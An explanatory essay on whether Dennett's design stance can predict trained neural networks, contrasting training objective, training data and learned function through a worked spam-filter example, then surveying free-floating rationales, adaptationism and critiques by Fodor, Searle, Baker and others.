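# The design stance toward artifacts shaped by selection rather than by a designer

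## What is the design stance, and what could it rest on for a trained network?

The design stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do from what it is designed to do, assuming that it works properly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it in 1971 as one of three strategies for predicting the behavior of machines, animals and people. Anyone who sets an alarm clock relies on it, because few people know how the clock works but everyone expects it to sound at the set time. Dennett applied the same strategy to plants, kidneys and hearts, whose features exist for reasons that nobody ever had in mind. He later called these reasons free-floating rationales.

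Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and many spam filters, are another difficult case. Engineers choose what a network should become good at and which examples it learns from, but an automatic procedure of small adjustments produces the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. Anyone who wants to predict a network's behavior from its design must therefore first decide what its design is.

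### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the stances through a chess-playing computer and an opponent who would like to know its next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's move from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. He would trace the input energy through every component until the machine printed a move. In principle this always works, and it is the only stance from which he could foresee a breakdown. In practice the machine has far too many variables, so people use the physical stance only when one obvious physical fact is enough to predict what the machine will do, such as an unplugged cable or a flooded cabinet.

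To predict a machine's reply from the design stance, an opponent needs its program. He can then follow the instructions by hand, without knowing what the machine is made of. He can treat the parts coarsely, as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or more finely, as multipliers and dividers or as transistors and switches. His prediction may still be wrong if the machine malfunctions, which he can't foresee by studying the program.

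The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An opponent predicts its move by working out which move is most rational given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information about the position. The prediction can fail if the machine breaks down, and also if the program plays weakly and misses the best move. Dennett thought the stance worth this added risk because the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He regarded the choice among the three stances as practical. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

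Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, set out two assumptions behind any design-stance prediction: the parts suit their purposes, and none of them is malfunctioning. (They also argue that Dennett conflated two stances, one that presupposes a designer and one that does not.) Either assumption can fail without the other. An alarm clock with a dead battery has a malfunctioning part, while one with a bell too faint to wake anyone has an unsuitable part, even if every part works as built. Dennett (1981) also pointed out, in *True Believers*, that only designed behavior is predictable from the design stance, so predicting what an alarm clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

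### What a thing is for, and how it is meant to work

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, noticed that Dennett's descriptions of the design stance allow two starting points. One is what a thing is for. Someone who believes that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound in smoke without knowing what is inside it. The other is how a thing is meant to work, as when someone predicts a chess computer's moves by following its program.

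The smoke alarm's purpose is enough to predict its behavior, because stating the purpose already states that the alarm should sound when there is smoke. The task is also easy enough that one can usually assume success. Neither is true of the chess program. A win is many moves away and depends partly on the opponent, and the program may well fail to achieve it. Knowing that the program was designed to win is also not enough to predict its move in the present position. As Millikan says, it would be risky to predict a win merely because somebody designed the machine to win, and a reasonable prediction requires at least some knowledge of how the machine is supposed to go about winning, even if only that it must make legal moves.

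On her account, even detailed knowledge of how an artifact works is knowledge of how it is intended to work. The circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer describes how the dryer should operate, so that a repairer can find out what has gone wrong if it stops operating that way. Engineers drew that diagram before they built the dryer, but nobody drew anything comparable for the inner workings of a trained network.

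### How training produces a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The weights determine the final output. They usually begin as random values, so the first outputs are useless.

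To improve them, engineers need a measure of error, called the loss. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer, a common choice of loss is $-\ln p$. That comes to about 0.1 when the network gives the correct answer 90 percent and about 4.6 when it gives it 1 percent. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight a small step the other way:

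$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the step lowers the weight. The procedure repeats this over many batches of examples, and no one decides at any point what a given weight is for.

In a language model, the correct answer is the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes such a model as a map from a partial sentence to a score for every possible next token, with gradient descent setting the weights. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model is given "The capital of Germany is" and should predict "Berlin", from a vocabulary that may contain about 100,000 tokens. To write a longer text, the model adds a token and runs again on the lengthened text.

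Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the further training that a chat model usually goes through. Developers first train the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. They then turn human raters' preferences between outputs into a reward score and adjust the weights to raise it. For mathematics or programming, the reward can also come from an automatic check of the answer. Lin stresses that these stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. Because a chat model has had several training objectives in succession, anyone who predicts its behavior from its objective must specify which one they mean.

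The word "function" has several meanings. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as, among other things, a function, which to a mathematician means a mapping from inputs to outputs. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) use an object's function to mean what somebody designed it to do. Vermaas and colleagues cite a survey that found 18 meanings of the word in engineering. Confusing the mathematical sense with the design sense can lead someone to believe that knowing what a network is for amounts to knowing what it computes. "Purpose" is the safer word for what a thing is for. The *learned function* of a network is the input-output rule that training left in the weights, together with the internal procedure that carries it out.

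### One spam filter, three predictions

A design-stance prediction of a network could rest on the training objective, the training data or the learned function. The *training objective* is the quantity that training raises or lowers. The *training data* are the examples on which engineers compute that quantity. The *learned function* is the function the network computes after training. A spam filter is a simple example of how the three can support different predictions.

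Engineers train such a filter on messages sorted by hand into spam and legitimate mail, as *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* explains. An early experiment, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, approximated a user's incoming mail by mixing spam with posts from the Linguist list, a moderated mailing list about linguistics. The paper observes that a message is spam because it was blindly mass-mailed, whatever its content. A filter that uses only the text can still work, because spam tends to have distinctive language and topics.

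Their filter used word statistics. Suppose instead that an engineer uses gradient descent to train a small network on the same kind of mixture. The network has one weight per word, adds the weights of the words in a message to get $s$, and outputs $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of spam. The mail program delivers anything below 10 percent, sends anything above 90 percent to the junk folder and attaches a warning to the rest. A man writes to his brother: "Are you free on Saturday? The garage by the university has an offer on winter tires, and we would both save money."

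If we assume the filter does what its engineer trained it to do, we can predict from the training objective that it will deliver a note from one brother to another. Training reduced the filter's errors in telling spam from legitimate mail, and such a note is not spam.

The training data suggest that this message will go to the junk folder. Every legitimate message in the data came from a linguistics mailing list, whereas this one is about tires. It also contains the words "free", "offer" and "money", which appeared mostly in advertisements in the training data.

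The learned function gives a third answer. Suppose the weights (invented for this example) are 1.2 for "free", 1.5 for "offer", 0.8 for "money", −3.3 for "university", and zero for every other word in the message. The sum is 0.2, the probability of spam is 55 percent, and the note arrives with a warning. Training gave "university" a large negative weight because linguists often sign their posts with the name of a university. Without that word, the sum would have been 3.5 and the probability 97 percent, as predicted from the data. A careful reader of the training messages might have noticed the signatures, but not how much weight training would give them, since "syntax" and "phonology" marked out the same posts.

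The third prediction comes true, and the filter is not broken, since it performs every addition correctly. The prediction from the objective failed because its other assumption, that the parts suit their purpose, was false. A large weight on "university" helped to sort the training messages but sorts a family's mail poorly. Researchers look for such weights in real classifiers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes selecting the words with the largest weights and labeling some of them by hand as genuine or spurious, to train a second classifier to tell the two apart.

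The learned function may not always be the right starting point for a prediction. In this filter each weight is attached to a word, so a person can see what it contributes. A large language model has billions of weights and no such labels. Running the model and recording its output is observation, and hardly a prediction from its design. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a diagram is not a design in his sense if it gives no information about what its elements are for, and a bare list of weights gives none. Knowing the task and the examples is not enough to recover the procedure either. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* compared a filter based on word probabilities with one that classifies a message by comparing it with stored messages, and the two performed equally well on average.

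Two of the three bases correspond roughly to Millikan's starting points. Predicting from the objective treats the network like a smoke alarm, and predicting from the learned function treats it like a chess program that nobody wrote. The training data have no counterpart in the chess computer. Their closest counterpart in Dennett's paper is the environment of an evolved species. He imagined visitors to another planet who use its dangers and resources to work out what the creatures there are likely to do.

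### "Just a text predictor"

People often say that a language model is just a text predictor. *Making the "stance" explicit*, a forum post on how people use Dennett's stances without saying so when they talk about AI, separates two claims in that sentence. The first, that engineers made the GPT models to predict the next token of a text, is correct from the design stance. The second, implied by "just", is that nobody needs to understand the model in any other way, and the first claim does not support it.

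For a chat model, even the first claim is out of date. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a product acquires a new purpose only if its makers redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, and it acquired a new purpose when the manufacturer reworked it as a toy, with colors and molds, after children started playing with it. Many people use WD-40, a water displacer, as a lubricant, but they find little evidence that the company ever reformulated the basic product for lubricating, so on their view it has not acquired that purpose. Chat models resemble Play-Doh because developers retrained them to answer questions and give advice.

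Their other argument is about explanation. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and a model trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the second gives good advice on whisking an egg. The obvious place to look for the explanation is the training data.

Some writers defend the phrase more carefully. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what these models do and finds it noteworthy that it is enough for reasoning problems they have not seen before. Read this way, the phrase describes the form of the output and implies no limit on ability. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a related point about the bare objective, that producing a document by repeatedly predicting the next token is statistically equivalent to generating the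 whole document. Lin accepts the phrase as an accurate description of the mechanism and objects only to its use as a complete account.

*Taming AI Bots* draws a strong conclusion from the training objective. It argues that successful training on next-token prediction keeps only the information that serves that task, so a model at this stage contains no meaning. But what a sentence means may help predict its next word. Whether a given network uses that meaning depends on the function it has learned, and the objective alone doesn't settle this.

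## How can a feature have a reason if nobody ever had that reason in mind?

A cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of another species. Almost as soon as it hatches, the young cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since chicks from those eggs would compete with it for the food its foster parents bring. But the young cuckoo knows nothing about competition, and its mother left before she could have taught it anything. Dennett used this example in a 1987 essay. The reason is a free-floating rationale, which means that it explains why the behavior exists even though no mind ever represented it.

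### How the reason makes a difference

Suppose that a cuckoo inherits from its mother either a tendency to eject eggs or a tendency to leave them alone. Half of the ejecting chicks survive to breed. Only a quarter of the others do, because the foster parents can't feed a full nest. (These numbers are invented.) If $p$ is the share of ejectors in one generation and $p'$ their share in the next, then

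$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{0.5}{0.25}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds that a chick has the tendency double with every generation, so if it starts in one chick in a thousand, it reaches about half of all chicks after ten generations and 99.9 percent after twenty.

Competition for food affects this calculation only through the two survival rates, and no chick has to know why they differ. If the other eggs never hatched, a chick would have no rivals, the two rates would be equal, and the tendency would not spread. Differential reproduction tracks the reason in the sense that the tendency spreads where the reason holds and not where it fails.

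The same reasoning separates what a feature is for from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, and the sound was a by-product of the pumping. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* the sound.

The first cuckoo chick to eject an egg is a less clear case. Presumably a mutation caused it to do so. The chick benefited, but it did not have the tendency because of any earlier benefit. Sober discussed this problem for the first *Stegosaurus* with fins that cooled it, and he was inclined to say that the fins were an adaptation only in later animals. On his view, the cuckoo's behavior acquired its rationale in later generations, once cuckoos had the tendency because it had benefited their ancestors.

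### From broken wings to bacteria

Dennett introduced the term in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), which defends describing animals as if they had beliefs and desires. His example was a trick of ground-nesting birds. When a predator approaches the nest, the parent flutters about as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it away from the chicks.

*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes a long passage in which Dennett wrote out the reasoning a bird would need if it had planned to feign a broken wing. The bird would have to know that it can't protect its chicks and that the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would also have to know that the predator would like to eat an adult bird but will only try if it expects to succeed, and that an apparently broken wing would create that expectation. Dennett thought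 it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. He suggested that a more realistic bird merely feels a sudden urge to do a silly dance.

He nevertheless kept the reasoning but attributed it to the evolving genotype instead of the individual bird. Birds perform the display today because it deceived predators in the past, whether or not the birds understand this. He also held that such a rationale supports predictions. Some moths have wing spots that look like eyes. These spots can only fool a predator that sees them, so where bats hunt the moths and birds do not, a biologist should not expect to find eyespots.

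In the 1987 essay, Dennett extended the idea to molecules. An enzyme that handles the amino acid isoleucine sometimes picks up a similar amino acid by mistake and then removes it, which keeps errors down to about 1 in 3,000. Nothing in the enzyme represents an error as an error, but nobody could explain why cells have this editing ability without mentioning errors, because removing those molecules helped cells only because they were the wrong ones. Dennett concluded that reasons are much older than anyone who could state them. Natural selection, which represents nothing itself, produced the brains that people use to represent reasons.

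*Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) made this point more generally. In it, Dennett described natural selection as an algorithm, a series of mindless steps, and argued that its products count as designs even though no intelligence guided it. In a later essay, which Benzon also quotes, he distinguished two meanings of "why?": "how come?", which asks what process led to something, and "what for?", which asks for its purpose. Evolution began in a world where only the first question had answers. Some readers suspected him of believing in ghosts. He replied that free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than centers of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them.

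By *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett had a slogan for the view, "competence without comprehension", which he applied to people as well as to butterflies and beavers. The New York Review of Books gives the examples of digesting a meal and moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob, both of which people do for reasons that are not their own.

### Working out what a thing is for

If nobody had the reason in mind, a biologist can't ask anyone about it and has to find it some other way. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) compared this problem to that of an archaeologist with an object whose makers left no instructions.

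In 1900 divers found the Antikythera mechanism, a complicated assembly of bronze gears, in an ancient Greek shipwreck. Dennett thought it was almost certainly a model of the heavens, rather than a clock or the machinery of a moving statue, because it would have made a good model. Researchers calculated how fast its wheels turned, and the periods accurately represented the planets' motions as the Greeks understood them.

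The same kind of argument can count against a proposed purpose. Medieval builders used a device called a cerce to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc believed that it was a movable support for the stones. John Fitchen later objected that an extended cerce would have been too weak to carry them and would have left irregularities in the vault's surface, which the surviving vaults do not have. He concluded that the cerce was only an adjustable template, and he strengthened his case by working out a better way the builders could have supported the stones.

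Both arguments assume that the makers were competent. If an object would have made a bad cherry-pitter, that is evidence that it was not a cherry-pitter. But this reasoning can identify an object's purpose only if someone has thought of that purpose. The stone "hand axes" that human ancestors made for perhaps a million years seem badly shaped for holding and chopping. William Calvin therefore suggested that people threw them, but evidence that they were badly designed as axes does not show that they were well designed as missiles.

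Dennett held that we interpret organisms in the same way. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what use such a circuit would be in a world without symmetrical structures like church fronts and suspension bridges. Plants and landscapes rarely look symmetrical, but an animal does when it faces the viewer. He therefore proposed that the circuit's signal means roughly that another animal is looking at the one receiving it. This would explain why a fish that detects such a pattern turns toward it and prepares to flee.

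We can use the method without knowing whether a designer was involved, because a purpose that a breeder had in mind can lead to the same design as one that nobody had in mind. Dennett imagined sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which of them breeders had shaped. The hen might reveal its breeding by neglecting its eggs, since breeders have removed the instinct to sit on them from some varieties. But the swallow might look like a pet because it likes nest sites built by carpenters, and the features that made the cheetah seem wild might also turn up in greyhounds, which people have bred for speed. Dennett asked several biologists whether selection by breeders leaves any sure marks, and they all agreed with him that it does not.

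### Why four eggs?

Dennett's example of the method in biology is a bird that lays four eggs. A biologist begins by assuming that four is better for the bird than three or five, and then asks what would have to be true to make it better. More eggs mean more chicks to feed, and the parents can collect only so much food. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation might go.

| Eggs laid | Share of chicks that survive | Chicks surviving per nest |
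|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 35% | 2.1 |

On average, a fourth egg adds 0.4 surviving chicks, but a fifth reduces the total by 0.3 because the extra chick takes food from the other four. If birds inherit their clutch size, those that lay four will leave the most descendants without having to count their eggs.

Suppose the biologist visits the nests and finds three eggs in nearly all of them. Dennett recommends that she ask what she has left out before concluding that the birds are badly designed. The table leaves out the mother's survival. Suppose that a mother with three chicks has a 60 percent chance of surviving to breed again, that the strain of a fourth chick lowers that chance to 30 percent, and that a mother who survives raises two more chicks on average. A mother who lays three eggs then raises an average of 2.4 + 0.6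 × 2 = 3.6 chicks over her life, and one who lays four raises 2.8 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. Two eggs are still too few if they raise her chance of survival only to 65 percent, because she then averages 3.1 chicks.

The biologist made up the new explanation to fit the nests. It becomes worth believing when it predicts something else. If a fourth chick exhausts the mother, mothers given an extra egg should return less often than the others the following spring, and the biologist can count them. If they return just as often, the explanation is wrong, and she has to look for another or give up the assumption that three is best.

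### Spandrels and the panda's thumb

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Pangloss is the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes noses exist to hold up spectacles. Gould and Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of adaptationism, the habit of treating each feature of an organism as the best solution to some problem. They objected that when one such explanation fails, adaptationists can invent another, and often accept it merely because it is plausible.

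The spandrels of the title are in St. Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. Wherever two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space beneath the dome. These spaces result from putting a dome on round arches, and they would be there even if nobody had decorated them. But mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted triangles for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that organisms also have features that exist as by-products of something else. A biologist who asks what such a feature is for will either find no purpose or invent one.

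A feature can also have a purpose now that does not explain where it came from. Gould called this exaptation, and the best-known case is the panda's thumb. Pandas strip leaves from bamboo with what looks like a thumb but is an enlarged wrist bone. Dennett preferred Gould's word to the older "pre-adaptation", which suggests that evolution had prepared the bone for its later use. The example also shows that a feature's purpose is a limited guide to its structure. Someone who knows only that the panda has a thumb for stripping bamboo can predict that it will grip a stem, but would probably also expect it to have finger joints, which it lacks.

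Dennett accepted that harmful traits can spread through a whole population and that the way an organism develops limits what selection can change, so he did not claim that evolution always finds the best design. He argued that biologists need to assume good design to get started. Without that assumption they have no expectation about how many eggs a bird should lay, so no count of eggs can surprise them. He admitted that an adaptationist whose predictions all come true learns very little, because failed predictions show that something is missing. In 1995 he added that looking for benefits is also the best way to discover constraints, which makes sense if a constraint shows up as a gap between the predicted optimum and what the animal does.

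Dennett's reply works well for clutch size, where a biologist can list the alternatives, measure most of their disadvantages and add an egg to see what happens. It works less well for a turkey's wattles, whose purpose Dennett did not claim to know. It also doesn't fully answer the original complaint. An experiment can rule out one hidden disadvantage, but the method has no rule for when a biologist should stop proposing new ones and consider that the feature may be a by-product.

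In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) conceded that a rationale doesn't guarantee that a useful feature will evolve. The philosopher Jon Ringen had written that principles of optimality predict that snails will evolve the best response to a parasite that castrates them. Dennett replied that the snails may fail to evolve it, and that the parasite will then either die out with its hosts or go on exploiting them indefinitely. Evolution offers "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight", he wrote, and he agreed with Lewontin that natural selection has no foresight. We can still use a rationale to predict where an existing feature will be found, as with the moths and their eyespots.

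### Does the rationale add anything to the pattern?

Benzon accepts nearly everything Dennett says about the bird with the broken wing except the term "free-floating rationale", which he considers a useless reification because it turns a way of describing something into a thing. On his view, the world contains a pattern of interaction among the bird, its chicks and the predator, and the rationale is a concept in the minds of people who have noticed this pattern. In a second essay, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), he argued that the rationale is redundant because, once a biologist has found the pattern, talk of a rationale makes nothing more predictable. To explain the display, she has to work out its advantages and disadvantages for each animal and show that known mechanisms could have produced it, and she can do both without mentioning rationales.

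Benzon is right that the word "rationale" adds no information to a complete account of costs and benefits. An asteroid's center of gravity likewise adds nothing to a complete list of its particles and their positions, but physicists use it because it lets them predict the asteroid's motion without the list. A rationale is similarly useful to a biologist who doesn't yet have the full account. If he has noticed only the pattern that birds flutter when foxes approach, he can't tell what to expect on an island where the only predator hunts by smell. Knowing that the display works by making the bird look like an easy meal gives him at least a guess. Benzon could reply that this knowledge is part of what he means by the pattern, in which case the disagreement is mostly about which word to use.

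### Is natural selection an agent?

Dennett often writes that "Mother Nature" chose a design for a reason, usually with quotation marks around the verb, but he means this as more than a figure of speech. He argues that biologists could describe selection without such language, but their descriptions would be cumbersome and would miss the general pattern. He therefore recommends taking the intentional stance toward natural selection.

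Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that natural selection is far too simple to be treated as an agent with beliefs and desires. Attributing beliefs to an agent helps to predict what it will do because beliefs can be false. For example, a driver who mistakes the clutch for the brake will not stop. Natural selection has nothing comparable to a false belief. Lightning might kill the sharp-sighted animals in a small group and spare the others, but over many generations in a large population such accidents even out. Biologists can then say that good eyesight spread because it helped animals to reproduce, without needing to add that Mother Nature believed it would. Desires are no easier to assign, because selection makes predators better at catching their prey and prey better at escaping, and it would be strange for a single agent to have both goals.

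Dennett compared selection with engineers, some of whom are dull and adopt the first solution that occurs to them. He saw only a difference of degree between selection and engineers. But even a dull engineer can build a bridge based on a false belief about the strength of a beam, and von Bülow finds no mistake of this kind in selection.

Von Bülow doesn't think the design stance suits the selection process either. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the handle from the hole, because someone made the two parts to fit. He sees no way to infer one part of natural selection from another like this, because nobody designed the process and it did not itself evolve to produce adaptations. He proposes a simpler "selection stance". Taking this stance means treating a process as a filter that keeps raising the level of some quality and of anything that promotes that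 quality. In natural selection, the quality is success in reproduction. The only assumption is that the filter makes progress in the long run.

This removes the agent but keeps the rationales. Feigning an injury lures a predator away, which protects the chicks. Von Bülow argues that such relations are real even if nobody has recognized them, as long as some possible observer could recognize and use them. To find them, a biologist still has to take the design stance toward the bird, and sometimes the intentional stance toward the predator. Von Bülow calls his arguments persuasive rather than compelling, but they seem right on this point. The clutch-size calculation needs figures for food and survival, and its result doesn't depend on whether anyone imagines Mother Nature doing it.

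He also argues that if the design stance required a designing agent, any agent capable of designing a bird would need a designer too, because it would itself be an intricate piece of design. That designer would need one as well.

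## Does predicting from design require a designer?

The regress that von Bülow describes is a problem only for people who believe that birds have designs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nothing has a design unless somebody designed it, so he could avoid the regress by concluding that birds have none. The design stance would then suit alarm clocks and chess programs, but a biologist who took it toward a bird would be relying on a fiction. Trained networks would be hard to classify, because engineers want them to do something but nobody plans their weights.

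### Order and design

Fodor (1996), in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, attacked Dennett's attempt to explain minds through natural selection. Fodor thought that design, unlike the order in a snowflake, requires a designer by definition. Dennett says that people have beliefs and desires because natural selection designed their brains. If only an agent with beliefs and desires can design anything, this explanation presupposes the beliefs and desires it should explain.

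Matthew Ratcliffe took this idea from Fodor. According to Vermaas and colleagues, Ratcliffe claimed that biologists get their concepts of purpose and adaptation by imagining Mother Nature as a designer, and that nobody could think of nature as designed in any other way.

Ratcliffe may be right about where the concepts come from, but the origin of a concept does not determine what it applies to. Perhaps nobody could have recognized the heart as a pump before people had built pumps, but hearts pumped blood long before that.

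Dennett replied to Fodor in *Granny versus mother nature* (1996) that the chief beauty of Darwin's theory is its power to explain how meaning can arise, in small steps, from things that have none. Fodor doubted exactly that, so the reply mostly restates the disagreement. Fodor later made his doubt more specific by asking, in a response to critics quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2007), whether anyone can speak of selection *for* a trait where there is no architect. He thought Darwin had overplayed the analogy between breeding, where somebody does the selecting, and natural selection, where nobody does. Harnad summarizes the claim in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* as "only minds can select".

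A breeder who keeps the fastest dogs may end up with long-legged ones, and she can say that she wanted speed. Natural selection has no breeder to ask, but we can tell from physiology that hearts were selected for pumping and not for the sound they make, because an animal could live with a silent heart but not with one that didn't pump. In other cases physiology may not be enough, such as when we try to tell whether a frog's ancestors benefited from catching flies or from catching small dark things that were nearly always flies.

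### Purposes that observers assign

John Searle thought that even a screwdriver has no purpose of its own. *Screwdriver Philosophy* quotes his view that functions, by which he means purposes, are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". It is a physical fact that hearts move blood, but according to Searle, this becomes the heart's purpose only because observers value survival and see that the heart contributes to it.

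Dennett found it absurd to claim that only conscious makers can give things real purposes. In a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that appears in Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*, he imagined two biologists arguing about an eagle's wings. One says they are adaptations for flying, and the other says they are racks for displaying decorative feathers. If real purposes required a conscious maker, neither biologist would be closer to the truth, although aeronautical engineers could settle the same question about an airplane.

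Searle has a partial answer, which is that the observers choose only the standard. Once the biologists agree to judge wings by what they contribute to survival and reproduction, whether flying or display contributes more is a factual question. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* challenges his account of artifacts instead. It accepts that designers deliberately shape a screwdriver and that users intend what it does to a screw, but objects that his further claim that being a screwdriver is relative to observers seems "either false or trivial".

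Searle's view makes purposes nearly useless for prediction. Someone who puts a stone on her papers already knows that it is heavy, and calling it a paperweight doesn't help her predict anything else about it. But if she learns that eagles have wings because wings let their ancestors fly, she has a reason to expect that an eagle she has never seen will fly.

### When is something broken?

A design-stance prediction assumes that no part is malfunctioning, so anyone who makes one needs some idea of what malfunction is. Lynne Rudder Baker objected in 1987 that, for artifacts, malfunction depends on what designers or users intend, an argument Vermaas and colleagues also set out. A silent alarm clock, for example, is broken only because somebody wanted it to sound. Calling an artifact broken or working therefore attributes intentions to someone, which belongs to the intentional stance.

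Baker then turned to organisms. If a kidney, like a clock, can malfunction only relative to someone's intentions, biologists can't take the design stance toward kidneys unless some agent has those intentions. The design stance then collapses into the intentional stance, and Dennett denies that evolution needs such an agent. If a kidney can instead malfunction regardless of anyone's intentions, Dennett is no longer treating organisms and artifacts alike. He could treat them alike again by saying that clocks can also malfunction regardless of anyone's intentions, but Baker thought that the design stance would then collapse into the physical stance.

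This last step is the weakest. A fact can be independent of everyone's intentions without being a fact about a thing's present physical state. Whether a rock is a meteorite depends on where it came from, and an exact copy made on Earth would not be one. Likewise, a kidney may count as malfunctioning because it fails to do what earlier kidneys did to keep their owners alive. A physicist who knew the position of every atom in the kidney, but nothing about its ancestry, could predict its behavior but not tell that it was malfunctioning.

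The history of a clock includes what its makers wanted, so the same account covers clocks and kidneys. Baker could still object that, for the clock, only the makers' intentions matter. Even so, she regarded malfunction as real, and argued in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker, 2009) that the standards by which artifacts fail are part of reality and not only of our concepts.

### Splitting the stance in two

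Vermaas and colleagues responded to these disputes by dividing the design stance in two. In the *teleological design stance*, the person making the prediction assigns purposes to the thing and its parts without assuming anything about anyone else's intentions. In the *intentional designer stance*, she assumes that another agent assigned the purposes and works out what that agent wanted and believed.

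They argue that engineers describe function both with and without reference to a designer's intentions. An engineer who describes a popcorn popper as turning corn, butter and electricity into popcorn and heat is referring to what its designers chose to provide for their customers. But an engineer investigating a gas tank explosion may report that an electrical switch acted as a detonator by giving off a spark, without meaning that anyone installed it to do that.

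Thinking about the designer can also correct a prediction. European customers find it odd when an online program asks for their state as well as their country. A rational agent would have no reason to ask, but the question makes sense once they consider what the program's designer believed about addresses.

The division meets Ratcliffe's objection. He is right that reconstructing a designer's goals requires treating the designer as an agent, but the investigator of the gas tank did not reconstruct anyone's goals. Vermaas and colleagues concede that the division does not meet Baker's objection. They want both stances to apply to organisms and artifacts, so she can ask what makes something a malfunction under each stance. Their definition of purpose does not help, because they adopt Searle's. The investigator assigned the switch the purpose of a detonator, which is enough to give it that purpose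 under Searle's definition, but no engineer would call the next switch faulty for failing to blow up the tank.

León and Lawler (2019), in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, think that Dennett was talking about a hypothetical designer all along, so his stance did not need dividing. An engineer who takes apart a competitor's product asks what an intelligent designer would have intended each part to do, and the answer can be useful even if no such person existed. Some literary critics similarly interpret poems through the intentions of an imagined author instead of the real one.

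This reading fits what Dennett says about birds. It fits less well with the program that asks for a state, because an ideal designer would have left the question out for Europeans. Only someone who considers what the real designer assumed will expect the program to ask Europeans for a state.

### Clothes stretchers and Babylonian jars

Dennett gave real designers little authority. He called the inventor "just another user" of the invention, whose intentions may be of only historical interest once other people find better uses for it. Old flatirons now serve as doorstops, and he suggested that an obsolete mainframe would make a good anchor for a large boat.

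Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen replied in 2008 that people do care what the inventor had in mind. León and Lawler describe some of the experiments behind this reply. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen told people about an inventor who built a device to stretch his clothes after they had shrunk in the wash. He later gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most people still said the device was for stretching clothes.

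In other experiments, participants did not always go by the inventor's intentions. When an inventor tied nylon strips to a pole to make a mop, participants wouldn't call it a mop, because nylon does not soak up water. When many people had adopted a new use for an object, participants favored that use over the original one. Vaesen and van Amerongen concluded that the inventor's intentions matter to some extent on either set of results, although psychologists disagree about how much.

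Their example from archaeology is a group of jars from the second century BC, often called the Babylonian or Baghdad batteries. The jars contain iron and copper and could work as electric cells, so Dennett's method suggests that they were batteries, but most scholars think they weren't. A rival explanation is that the jars held sacred scrolls, and that their makers added the metals because they believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. An archaeologist would never discover that reason by asking what the jars do well.

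León and Lawler answer that Dennett was recommending the part of ordinary practice that works, and that experiments on how people usually reason can't refute a recommendation. They also point out that Dennett took historical circumstances into account. He once imagined Martians examining the chip from an early electronic typewriter with a screen. The chip was a complete computer, and the Martians would misjudge its job unless they knew that manufacturers found it cheaper to install one than to design something simpler.

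Physical evidence counted against the battery theory. Researchers found that some proposed uses required parts that were missing, and chemical analysis showed that the reactions required by others had not taken place. León and Lawler nevertheless admit that Dennett might have to call the jars batteries in some sense, even though their owners had no idea of it. They consider this a more serious difficulty for him than anything in Vaesen and van Amerongen's paper.

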